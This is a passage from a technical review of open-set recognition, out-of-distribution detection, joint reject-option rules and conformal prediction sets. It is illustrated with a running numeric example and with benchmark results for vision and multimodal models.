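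Scheirer's group then trained a support vector machine to keep both this risk and the training error low. Their *1-vs-Set machine* adds a second flat boundary parallel to the usual one, so that a class occupies the slab between the two instead of everything on one side. With one measurement, the slab is an interval, such as 2 to 6.33 for class B, and the classifier would reject x = 12. But if the boundary between A and B doesn't depend on a second measurement y, the slab extends without limit along y, and an input with x = 4 and y = 1,000 would still count as B.

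According to Geng and colleagues, a later version from the same group closed this gap by making the probability of a class fall as an input moves away from the training data. It first applies a one-class support vector machine, which learns a region around the known data, and rejects the input if the resulting probability is below 0.001. If the input is not rejected, a second support vector machine chooses between the classes.

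These methods must estimate how far a genuine member of a class may lie from the rest, and only the most extreme training examples are informative about that. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that this is why many of these methods use *extreme value theory*. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values have. A builder can therefore fit one of these families to the largest distances in the training data without modelling the smaller ones.

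Bendale and Boult's *OpenMax* (2016) applied the idea to neural networks. For each class, it averages the score vectors of correctly classified training examples and fits an extreme value distribution to the largest distances from that average. When a new input arrives, it lowers each of the leading class scores according to how extreme the input's distance from that class's average is, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" entry. Softmax then divides the probability among k + 1 entries instead of k. Among a thousand training examples of B, the furthest would probably lie a little over three standard deviations from the centre. OpenMax would therefore move almost all of B's score to "unknown" at x = 12, which is eight standard deviations away, but would change almost nothing at x = 4.2.

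### Features that a classifier never needed

Li and colleagues published the broadest criticism of these detectors in 2025, at the machine learning conference ICML. A classifier learns features that separate the known classes from each other, and its training doesn't reward features that separate those classes from anything else. A distance detector therefore measures whether the features are unusual, and a detector based on class scores measures whether the label is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

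The network they trained on airplanes, cats and trucks correctly classified about 95% of images from those three classes. But when they used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also trained a small network on cars and trucks, and its confidence for dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence for trucks.

Because these are toy classifiers, the researchers also tested 14 larger networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The unknown inputs came from ImageNet-OOD, which has photographs from other classes in ImageNet's larger parent collection; iNaturalist, which has plants and animals; and Textures. They measured *FPR@95*, the share of unknown-class inputs a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs. In the running example, FPR@95 would be almost 0% for an unknown class centred on 12 and 95% for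 one with the same distribution as B. The average over all networks and collections was 66.5% for class confidence and above 60% for the highest score, entropy and the energy score.

One of their results is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral accepted at least 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI, at the same threshold. But SNLI uses the same three labels and differs mainly in taking its sentences from image captions, so a builder may want the model to accept its pairs.

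### The oracle test

A distance detector can fail because known and unknown inputs have the same features, or because their features differ in only a few directions and variation in the other directions hides the difference. Li and colleagues devised a test to separate these causes. They used the features of four networks trained on ImageNet to train an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both known and unknown inputs. No real detector has such labels. If the oracle still confuses some inputs, they count the amount by which its AUROC falls short of 1 as error due to indistinguishable features.

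To measure the effect of irrelevant features, they found the directions in which the features of known and unknown inputs, taken together, varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the best AUROC on each task. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the detector and the oracle. So most of the information was present in the features, but the distance formula gave it too little weight.

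A builder can't copy this selection, because it requires examples of the unknown inputs. The selection also doesn't carry over from one kind of unknown input to another. The 32 directions that helped a small vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and the iNaturalist photographs.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible for any method based on those features. This is slightly overstated, because the oracle can only draw flat boundaries and a curved one might separate more of the inputs. The finding about irrelevant features doesn't depend on the error being irreducible.

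### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Adding a distance score to a class-confidence score should help if the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues found that a simple sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was no more consistent. Class scores are computed from the network's features, so they can't separate known and unknown inputs whose features coincide.

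**Outlier exposure** resembles the training with noise images that Hein and colleagues proposed, but uses real photographs. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it improved detection of most unknown collections, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes. That loss may be serious for a builder who expects blurred or noisy inputs.

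Adding an "unknown" class works only for unknown objects that resemble that class's training examples, as in the keyboard and porcupine experiment described earlier.

**Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** These keep many plausible versions of a model instead of one. They split the uncertainty of the combined prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each version + disagreement between versions

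The disagreement, or *epistemic uncertainty*, reflects what the model could still learn from more data. Li and colleagues object to using it as a sign of novelty because it shrinks as data on the known classes accumulate, although unknown classes are as likely to turn up as before. They trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the versions converged and novelty detection worsened until it was close to that of a single ordinary model.

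Their argument applies to models whose parameters become nearly certain with enough data, but not to every Bayesian model. A Gaussian process, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training points, normally stays uncertain far from its data, so it would flag x = 12 after any amount of training. But its uncertainty is in effect a measure of distance, so it would miss x = 4.2 for the same reason as other distance detectors.

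Larger networks with more varied training have features that separate more kinds of input, but the improvement on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on a vast collection of internet images, the oracle still had an error of over 5%. The best of six practical detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and the number of irrelevant directions again explained much of the difference.

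### Why low density is not a high probability of novelty

Another possible remedy is to drop the classifier and train a *generative model*, which learns the distribution of the known data itself. A good one would provide p(x) even for images. But a builder wants the probability that an input is novel, which also depends on what the unknown inputs look like. If q(x) is their density and π their share of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives

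P(novel | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

For a given π, this depends on the ratio of q to p, and p alone doesn't determine it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with known and unknown inputs that follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, respectively, and standard deviation 1. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that an input x is unknown is 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 2x)).

| x | Density of known inputs | Probability of novelty |
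|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.98 |

A density threshold has to treat the inputs −3 and 3 alike because they have the same low density, even though −3 is almost certainly known and 3 is almost certainly novel. A threshold of 0.01, for example, would flag −3 as novel but accept 1.5.

A more accurate model of the known data can be a worse detector. With the correct mean of 0, ranking inputs by density gives an AUROC of 0.855. If we set the model's mean too low, it gives high values a lower density than low ones, and the AUROC rises. As the mean goes to minus infinity, the AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible value here, even though the model no longer describes the known data at all. The AUROC rises only because the unknown inputs tend to be higher than the known ones. If the unknown inputs had a mean of −2, the same distorted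 model would have an AUROC near 0.08.

Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Under the known distribution, x = −2 and x = 2 are equally dense. If an instrument reports exp(x) instead of x, the density becomes 0.40 at the first and 0.007 at the second. The ratio of q to p doesn't change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

Experiments with real images fit this account. Li and colleagues modelled ImageNet features with one bell-shaped cluster per class, the model behind Mahalanobis distance, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fit the known data steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. Generative models of faces that fit their data better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and beyond a certain point detection declined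 as fit improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could accurately reconstruct many of the textures from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

How novel a case appears also depends on the model's level of detail. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that distinguishes breeds will rate every dog as far more novel than any cat. Someone who wants to detect other species needs a model of "dog" and "cat" that ignores breeds.

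Some researchers replace density with *typicality*, which measures whether an input belongs to the region where most of the data fall. With many independent normal measurements, each with mean zero, the point where all of them are zero has the highest density, but almost no real input comes close to it. Whether a test finds this point typical depends on which property the builder chooses. Its distance from the centre, which is zero, is highly unusual, but the average of its measurements is ordinary.

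Density thresholds can still be useful. If unknown inputs are spread evenly over the range of measurements, q(x) is constant, and the inputs with the lowest density are the most likely to be novel. The threshold in the running example is then the best rule. A builder who uses it should have some reason to think that unknown inputs are scattered widely and don't cluster near a known class.

### Easier unknown classes and wide pre-training

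The best reply to Li and colleagues is that many detectors work well in practice, and few builders now have to use features learned only from the known classes. Results can be close to perfect when the unknown classes differ clearly from the known ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used the multimodal model Qwen2-VL with types of food as the known classes. Its method had an average FPR@95 of 2.6% and an AUROC of 0.993 on collections of unrelated images.

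Pre-training on varied data also weakens the central premise of the criticism. Training on many kinds of animal can lead a network to represent dogs and cats differently, even if a later classifier uses only "cat". *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several general-purpose vision models as detectors for ImageNet, without further training on ImageNet. DINOv2, combined with distance to the nearest training examples, did best by a large margin. Further training on the known classes did not reliably improve detection, although people generally expected it to.

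Li and colleagues concede that wide pre-training generally helps. Class confidence accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-50, while the highest score accepted 45% with the largest DINOv2 network. In a comparison of 54 networks, they found a particularly large improvement in those pre-trained on ImageNet's parent collection. ImageNet-OOD comes from that collection, so those networks had already been trained on the supposedly unknown classes. A builder can get the same benefit, but only for unknown classes that the pre-training happened to cover.

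Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to training data that included memos, the supposedly "unknown" class. After he removed memos and retrained the models, the same detector scored 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on three other document types left out of training. Detecting fairly similar classes can therefore work much better than the dog experiment suggests.

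That mistake doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues, who left dogs out of training. Balachandran's check for it flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of known and unknown collections, and that pair is difficult anyway. Even after he corrected the error, a reader trained with labels separated known from unknown inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 in 19 settings, and no detector without labels matched it. The oracle test showed the same pattern on different data.

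The hardest recent test suggests that better networks have not solved the problem of look-alikes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". Annotators confirmed that each image shows an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes. The group tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best combination, DINOv3 with a variant of Mahalanobis distance, still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. For one of the strongest networks, FPR@95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an older benchmark whose makers had also checked every image by hand.

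These images are deliberately difficult, because human labellers had already mistaken them for known classes. Over half show a close relative of the originally labelled class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The 64% therefore suggests that even a strong detector will accept most look-alikes of this kind, but it does not estimate how many unknown inputs an ordinary product would accept.

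### Vision-language models and their lists of names

Vision-language models such as CLIP are trained on images of almost everything, but they still label each image with a name from the user's list. They convert the image and each name into vectors and choose the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the list brings back the closed-world assumption, however varied the training images were.

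They tested six such classifiers on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, using each image twice. One run offered all 1,000 names. The other left out the correct name, so every answer was wrong. They then set thresholds on three measures of confidence. When the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run, only 46–58% of all accepted answers were correct, even with the better measures. To make 95% of accepted answers correct, they had to discard almost nine in ten correct answers from the best model and more from the others. (These percentages depend on the test's mixture, in which half of the runs had no correct option.)

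Raw similarity between image and name was less reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs than confidence computed relative to the other names. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) likewise argues that strong agreement between image and text is enough for classification but not for reliably detecting unknown inputs.

Miller and colleagues found that adding names to the list made the models worse both at recognising known classes and at rejecting unknown ones. The added names came from WordNet, a large lexical database, and were related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. Each added name is another chance for a wrong match, so adding an entire dictionary is unlikely to solve the problem of missing names.

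They also tried adding entries to the list of names and counting the answer as "unknown" whenever one of these entries scored highest. With 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" added, the model ImageBind gave a listed name in 22,872 of the 50,000 runs that had no correct option, compared with all 50,000 before. But its accuracy on known classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. In some models, the strings mostly caught low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

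Later methods choose these negative entries more carefully. Some take the dictionary words least similar to the known names, and others have a language model suggest plausible names for unknown classes. They then score an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on known names. *Vision Also You Need* reports excellent results, although Miller and colleagues failed with a longer list, partly because its added names serve only as signs of novelty and its unknown images had little in common with food. A word chosen for being unlike every known name would help less when an unknown fish looks like a known one.

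The problem is at least as severe for models that find and label several objects in one picture. Miller and colleagues tested seven such models, most of which already had a "background" class. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct.

### Whether newer multimodal models choose "none of these"

Models that answer in words can in principle name a class that isn't on the list they are given, or say that none fits. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked several such models to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. The models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list. Earlier evaluations counted such replies as errors, but Kisel and colleagues replaced each with the most similar listed name. For Qwen3-VL, 39% of these replacements were correct.

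Replacing unlisted replies with listed class names makes sense for measuring accuracy, since many of these replies are synonyms for a listed class. In a product, however, it would turn a correct name for an unknown class into the name of a wrong known one. It would be better to keep the original reply and check whether it means the same as a listed name.

Explicitly instructing a model to reject unfamiliar cases has had mixed results. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) told GPT-4o to name one of the listed categories or reply "unknown". For recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones, GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on photographs of household and office objects, but 55.0 on a clip-art collection and 53.5 on flowers. The low score on flowers, which closely resemble one another, is consistent with the trouble other detectors have with look-alikes.

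In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about videos. In one version they replaced it with "None of the above", and in another they gave the model no hint that an answer might be missing. Some results on one of their two collections follow.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose "None of the above" | Noticed without a hint |
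|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 74.6% | 21.0% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 79.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

The most accurate model in the table was the worst at detecting that the correct answer was missing. The models were almost as confident in their wrong choices as they had been when the correct option was present. Showing them more frames of each video raised their accuracy but made them less likely to choose "None of the above".

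Instructing a model to check each option against the video before answering helped. On the other collection, Qwen3-VL's rate of choosing "None of the above" rose from 17% to 48%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67% to 64%, and its replies grew from about 8 tokens (words or parts of words) to over 1,000. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, it detected this in only 4% of cases, even with the instruction.

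These rates don't show whether a model chooses "None of the above" too often, because the original questions didn't offer that option. A model that always chose it would have scored 100%. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a stricter measure, dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a solvable question correctly and abstains on its unsolvable counterpart.

Wang and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest. *MMOOC* (2026) tests models, including the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-ended questions that they should decline to answer. Strong models generally did well when an image was ambiguous, when the question assumed something false about it, or when the necessary background knowledge was missing. They had much more difficulty when a spatial or physical fact could not be determined from the image.

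## Combining the two, and what a rejection still leaves unsaid

A reject option catches x = 2 and a novelty detector catches x = 12, so it makes sense to use both. Dubuisson and Masson described such a rule in *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes* (1993). The rule first computes the combined density of the known classes and withholds an answer if that density is below a threshold, which is called *distance rejection*. For the remaining inputs, it applies Chow's rule, which produces the ambiguity rejections.

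With the thresholds used earlier, 0.013 for density and 0.9 for class confidence, the rule gives an ambiguity rejection at x = 2, a distance rejection at x = 12 and the answer "B" at x = 4.2. It rejects about 7.8% of known cases, and ambiguity rejections account for 6.8 percentage points of that.

The rule gives a reason for each rejection, but not a way to set the two thresholds together. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues (2006), in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*, point out that the two stages interact, so improving one may make the other worse. Separate thresholds can also let through an input that is somewhat doubtful and somewhat unusual, even if the two problems together make an answer too risky.

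### The joint rule with the lowest expected cost

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule by putting a cost on each kind of mistake. Rejecting a known input costs c_in, accepting an unknown one costs c_out, and giving a known input the wrong class costs 1 − c_in − c_out. With p(x) and q(x) again as the densities of known and unknown inputs, the expected costs at x are

answering: (1 − c_in − c_out) · p(x) · (1 − class confidence) + c_out · q(x)

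rejecting: c_in · p(x)

The classifier should reject when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by p(x) gives their Lemma 3.1, which is to reject when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − class confidence) + c_out · q(x)/p(x) > c_in

The left-hand side is the sum of an error term and a novelty term. If c_out is 0, only the error term remains, which gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, confusing the known classes with one another carries no penalty and only the ratio q(x)/p(x) matters. The unknown class cancels out of class confidence, but the rule can still use class confidence safely because the ratio supplies the missing information.

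The share of unknown inputs in use also matters, but here it is hidden in the constants. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, make it explicit. If a wrong class costs 1, their rule is to reject when

(1 − class confidence) + L · π/(1 − π) · q(x)/p(x) > R

where π is the share of unknown inputs, R is the cost of rejecting a known input, and L is the extra cost of answering an unknown input instead of rejecting it. Setting c_in and c_out to 0.1 is equivalent to R = 0.125 and, if L is 1, to one unknown input in nine.

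A builder who can't name these costs can set targets instead. One option is to set a minimum share of known inputs to accept and a maximum share of unknown ones. Another is to replace that maximum with a minimum share of known inputs among everything accepted. Franc and colleagues prove that the rule with the fewest errors on accepted known inputs still compares a weighted sum of the same two quantities with a threshold. The first option, unlike the second, doesn't require π.

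### Two assumptions about the unknown class

To apply the rule to the running example, we need to assume some q(x). Unknown inputs could be spread evenly between −20 and 20, which makes q(x) 0.025 throughout that range, or they could come from a single class that resembles B, with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.5. With both constants at 0.1, the rule rejects an input when the sum of the two terms exceeds 0.1.

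| Unknown inputs | x | Error term | Novelty term | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from −20 to 20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.046 | reject |
| Even from −20 to 20 | 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹² | reject |
| Even from −20 to 20 | 4.2 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | accept |
| Close to B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.000006 | reject |
| Close to B | 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ | accept |
| Close to B | 4.2 | 0.0001 | 0.34 | reject |

The decisions for x = 12 and x = 4.2 are reversed, although the known classes, the classifier and the costs are the same.

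Under the even distribution, the rule rejects inputs below −2.04, between 1.41 and 2.59, and above 6.04. These regions contain 9.5% of known inputs and 83% of unknown ones. If the unknown class is close to B, the rule rejects inputs between 1.51 and 2.49 and between 3.65 and 5.68. It then rejects about 95% of the unknown class, but the upper interval also contains 59% of the members of B.

Accepting x = 12 follows from the assumption about q(x), although it looks absurd, because an unknown class with a standard deviation of 0.5 would produce such a value even more rarely than B would. Anyone who observed x = 12 should conclude that the assumption was wrong.

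A builder who can't decide between the two could assume an even mixture of them. The rule then rejects all three inputs, along with more than half of the genuine members of B. Whether so many false rejections are acceptable depends on how likely the look-alike is, which we can't learn from the data on A and B.

### Estimating the rule in practice

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the rule. Their *black-box* version needs only known examples. It combines any existing confidence measure with any existing novelty score, which it treats as the density ratio. They prove that the extra loss is small if both estimates are close to the true values. But a novelty score may rank inputs well and still be far from the ratio, and the sum then gives it the wrong weight.

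The other version estimates the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected in use, which contain both known and unknown cases. While learning to classify, the network also learns to tell its training examples from this mixture, which gives an estimate of the mixture's density relative to p(x). If a share w of the mixture is known, then

mixture density / p(x) = w + (1 − w) · q(x)/p(x)

The builder finds w by looking at inputs that the unknown class never produces, where the right-hand side is just w. If w is 0.9 and the relative density at some input is 1.2, then q(x)/p(x) is (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3.

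The experiments used randomly chosen known examples to find w. This works when unknown inputs look different from known ones, but fails when they look similar. If the unknown class is close to B, the relative density averages exactly 1 over random members of A and B, whatever the true w, so the formula for the ratio divides by zero. Members of A near 0 would give the right value, but to choose them a builder must already know roughly where the unknown class lies.

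They tested both versions with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, weighting an accepted unknown input three times as heavily as a misclassified known one. In every comparison, one of the two versions had the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. The version with unlabelled inputs did best in five of seven comparisons when those inputs included the same unknown collection as the test, but in only three of ten when they included a different one.

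With ImageNet, the result depended heavily on the novelty score. One black-box rule used the *residual*, the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions in which known inputs vary. It beat class confidence on five of eight collections of unknown inputs and lost on the other three. When the same rule used a score based on the overall size of the features, it lost on all eight.

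### Multiplying the scores or tuning their weights

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had earlier proposed multiplying the two kinds of evidence. Their method, SIRC, rejects an input when

(1 − class confidence) · (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

is too high. S is a score that is higher for familiar inputs, a is three standard deviations below the average of S on known data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. An input of average familiarity has its doubt multiplied by 1.05, so class confidence decides almost alone. At six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21.

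SIRC was designed this way because many novelty detectors are bad at catching the classifier's own mistakes. The experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and set each threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified known inputs.

| Score | Unknown inputs accepted | Misclassified known inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Class confidence | 43% | 52% |
| Energy score | 35% | 70% |
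| SIRC with the residual | 35% | 52% |

The figures for unknown inputs are averages over nine collections. The energy score reduced the share of unknown inputs accepted, but it accepted many more errors on known classes. SIRC achieved the same reduction without that increase in accepted errors.

The multiplication can fail when class confidence is extremely high. At x = 12, the doubt is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If S is minus the distance to the nearest class centre, the factor is about 16,000 and the product is far smaller than for a typical B, so SIRC would accept x = 12. With squared distance, the factor is about 10²¹ and SIRC would reject it. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the best rule adds the two terms, so a product can't match it in general.

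Franc and colleagues keep the sum and let the builder use examples of known and unknown inputs to tune the novelty score's weight. Their example has three overlapping known classes and an unknown class in the middle of one of them. The task was to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Class confidence alone could not meet both targets. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known inputs, which the tuned sum reduced to 13.3%.

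The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, adding nearest-neighbour distance to class confidence gave an error rate of 0.652% among accepted known inputs, compared with 0.665% for distance alone and 0.676% for confidence alone. The weight in the sum was also chosen on the same examples used for scoring, so the sum could not do worse than either measure alone.

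### What known classes alone can teach

The joint rule needs q(x), but most builders have data only on the known classes. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when such data are enough. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm trained only on known inputs gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

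If every combination of known and unknown inputs is possible, detection is not learnable with any useful set of rules. This is clearest when known and unknown inputs overlap. An algorithm without data on unknown inputs can't tell how common they are, so it needs one rule that works for any share. A rule can avoid all mistakes on known inputs by accepting everything, or all mistakes on unknown inputs by rejecting everything. But if some inputs could be either, no rule can avoid both kinds of mistake, and the best compromise depends on how common unknown inputs are.

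Fang and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when known and unknown inputs never coincide. Their proof covers rules of limited complexity, including those that a neural network of fixed size can represent. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but a related theorem for a single known class requires a model that can represent almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into known and unknown. They obtain similar results for AUROC, so changing the measure doesn't remove the difficulty. They conclude that, in practice, nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

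*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic result by distinguishing two guarantees. With *uniform* learnability, a builder can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, whichever permitted distribution is the real one. With *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good enough detector, but nobody can put an upper limit on the number of examples beforehand.

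| What the builder may assume | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs occupy separate regions | no | no |
| A gap of at least a known width separates the regions | yes | if the known region has limited size |
| The regions are separate, and the known or unknown density is smooth | yes | if the known region has limited size |
| The regions are separate, and the known region is convex (no holes or dents) | no, with two or more measurements | no |
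| As above, and known inputs have a density | yes | no |

Novelty detection can fail even when known and unknown inputs occupy separate regions, because those regions can be arbitrarily close. However many known examples there are, unknown inputs might fill the spaces between them. A detector that accepts inputs in those spaces may accept unknown ones, while one that rejects them may reject nearly every new known input. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). With a tenth of inputs unknown, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

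A gap between known and unknown inputs solves this. If no unknown input can lie within a distance of 1 of a known one, the detector can safely accept everything within 1 of a training example. As examples accumulate, these neighbourhoods cover more of the known inputs. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the known region, so the uniform guarantee requires a limit on that size.

Smoothness has a similar effect, because a smooth density can't jump from zero to a high value. If the unknown density is smooth and is zero wherever known inputs occur, few unknown inputs can lie very close to known ones. If instead the known density is smooth, few known inputs can lie near the unknown region, so the detector can accept areas where known examples are dense.

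These results may explain why detectors often work on benchmarks whose unknown images differ clearly from the known ones. They don't help with x = 4.2, because assuming a gap rules out any unknown class that resembles B so closely.

### Estimating how often new classes will occur

A builder can sometimes estimate the share of unknown inputs, π, even without knowing what they look like. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case belongs to a class not yet seen is

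number of classes seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose an expert names the class of each of 1,000 cases drawn at random from actual use, without having to choose from a list. The expert assigns 960 cases to A or B and 28 to other classes that each occur at least twice. The last 12 cases belong to 12 different classes that each occur once. By direct count, 4% of the cases fall outside the present list. If the builder then adds every class in the sample to the list, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of cases still outside it is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

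This works because a case removed at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its class is missing from the other 999 only if it was the sole example of that class, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 cases. With only 12 such cases, the estimate could easily be off by half a percentage point.

The share of inputs that are unknown can change a decision. With the unknown class close to B, R = 0.125 and L = 1, the novelty term at x = 4.2 is 0.14 if 4% of inputs are unknown, so the rule rejects. If only 1.2% are unknown, the term is 0.04 and the rule accepts.

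The estimate assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, which is usually untrue of training sets. If someone collects 500 examples of A and 500 of B, no class has exactly one example, so the formula returns zero, but that zero only reflects how the data were collected. The assumption also fails if new classes appear later, such as a new product or a new disease. Even when the assumption holds, the estimate provides only π. The builder still has to find q(x), because knowing that 1.2% of cases will be new doesn't help to recognise them.

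### What a single "reject" leaves out

Even with the right q(x), the joint rule gives the same output for every case it rejects. Under the even distribution, it rejects x = 2 for doubt and x = 12 for novelty, but whoever receives the rejection can't tell which reason applied. Some rejections depend on both. At x = 2.55, the error term is 0.08 and the novelty term is 0.03, and neither would be enough alone.

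The reason for a rejection determines what to do next. Another measurement may settle the doubt at x = 2 if A and B differ on it. At x = 12, a measurement chosen to separate A from B could be useless, and it would be better to check the instrument and then ask an expert what the case is. If similar cases keep arriving, the builder may need to add a class.

A rejection also discards the classifier's partial results. Suppose a program that reads handwritten digits can't distinguish a 4 from a 9 in a postcode. It has still ruled out the other eight digits, which might be enough to find the address. If it simply rejects the digit, the next program gets no more information than it would from an unreadable smudge.

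A rejection also omits the strength of the evidence. A classifier with a threshold of 0.9 rejects inputs with class confidences of 0.89 and 0.5 in the same way, even though these are quite different situations for a doctor deciding whether to repeat a test.

Separate novelty flags restore some of this information, but flagging is also a choice between two classes, "known" and "novel", and it can be wrong. Under the even distribution, the outer limits of −2.04 and 6.04 flag about 2% of known inputs and 80% of unknown ones. If only one input in a thousand is unknown and the limits stay the same, about 96% of the flags will be false alarms.

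Many uses arguably don't need more than this. Xia and Bouganis argue that a system doesn't have to separate misclassified known inputs from unknown ones if it should reject both. This is right when every rejected case gets the same treatment, as when a mail-sorting machine sends unreadable envelopes to a clerk. If the treatment differs, the builder can keep Dubuisson and Masson's two kinds of rejection and also show the reviewer the class probabilities. A competent reviewer who sees the original input can often work out the rest.

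That arrangement is simple and easy to check, and it is probably the best choice for a system with few rejections and enough staff. It works less well when reviewers are scarce or when another program has to act on the result. For instance, a program that chooses the next medical test needs a list of the diagnoses that are still possible, which two flags don't provide.

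## Answering with a set of classes

A *prediction set* is an answer that lists every class still considered possible. It may contain one class, several or none. For a postcode digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the set would be {4, 9}. A program that chooses the next medical test can also work with a prediction set.

The best-known way to build such sets is *conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s. It works with any classifier and limits how often the set omits the correct class.

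### From a score to a set

The builder first chooses an unusualness score, which is higher when an input fits a class less well. In the running example, the score can be the distance from the class centre, which is |x| for A and |x − 4| for B.

The builder then computes the score for labelled cases kept out of training, the *calibration cases*. Suppose there are 999 from each class. A new input gets a *p-value* for each class, which is roughly the share of that class's members that are at least as unusual as the input:

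p-value = (1 + number of calibration members at least as unusual) / (1 + number of calibration members)

At x = 2, about 45 of the 999 members of B lie at least as far from the centre, so the p-value for B is about 46/1,000. At x = 12, none do, so the p-value is 1/1,000, the lowest possible.

Finally, the builder picks an error level and keeps every class whose p-value is above it.

| Input | p-value for A | p-value for B | Set at 1% | Set at 5% |
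|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.046 | 0.046 | {A, B} | empty |
| x = 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | empty | empty |
| x = 4.2 | 0.001 | 0.84 | {B} | {B} |

At 1%, the sets distinguish doubt at x = 2 from novelty at x = 12 with one rule and one threshold. The look-alike at x = 4.2 still gets {B}.

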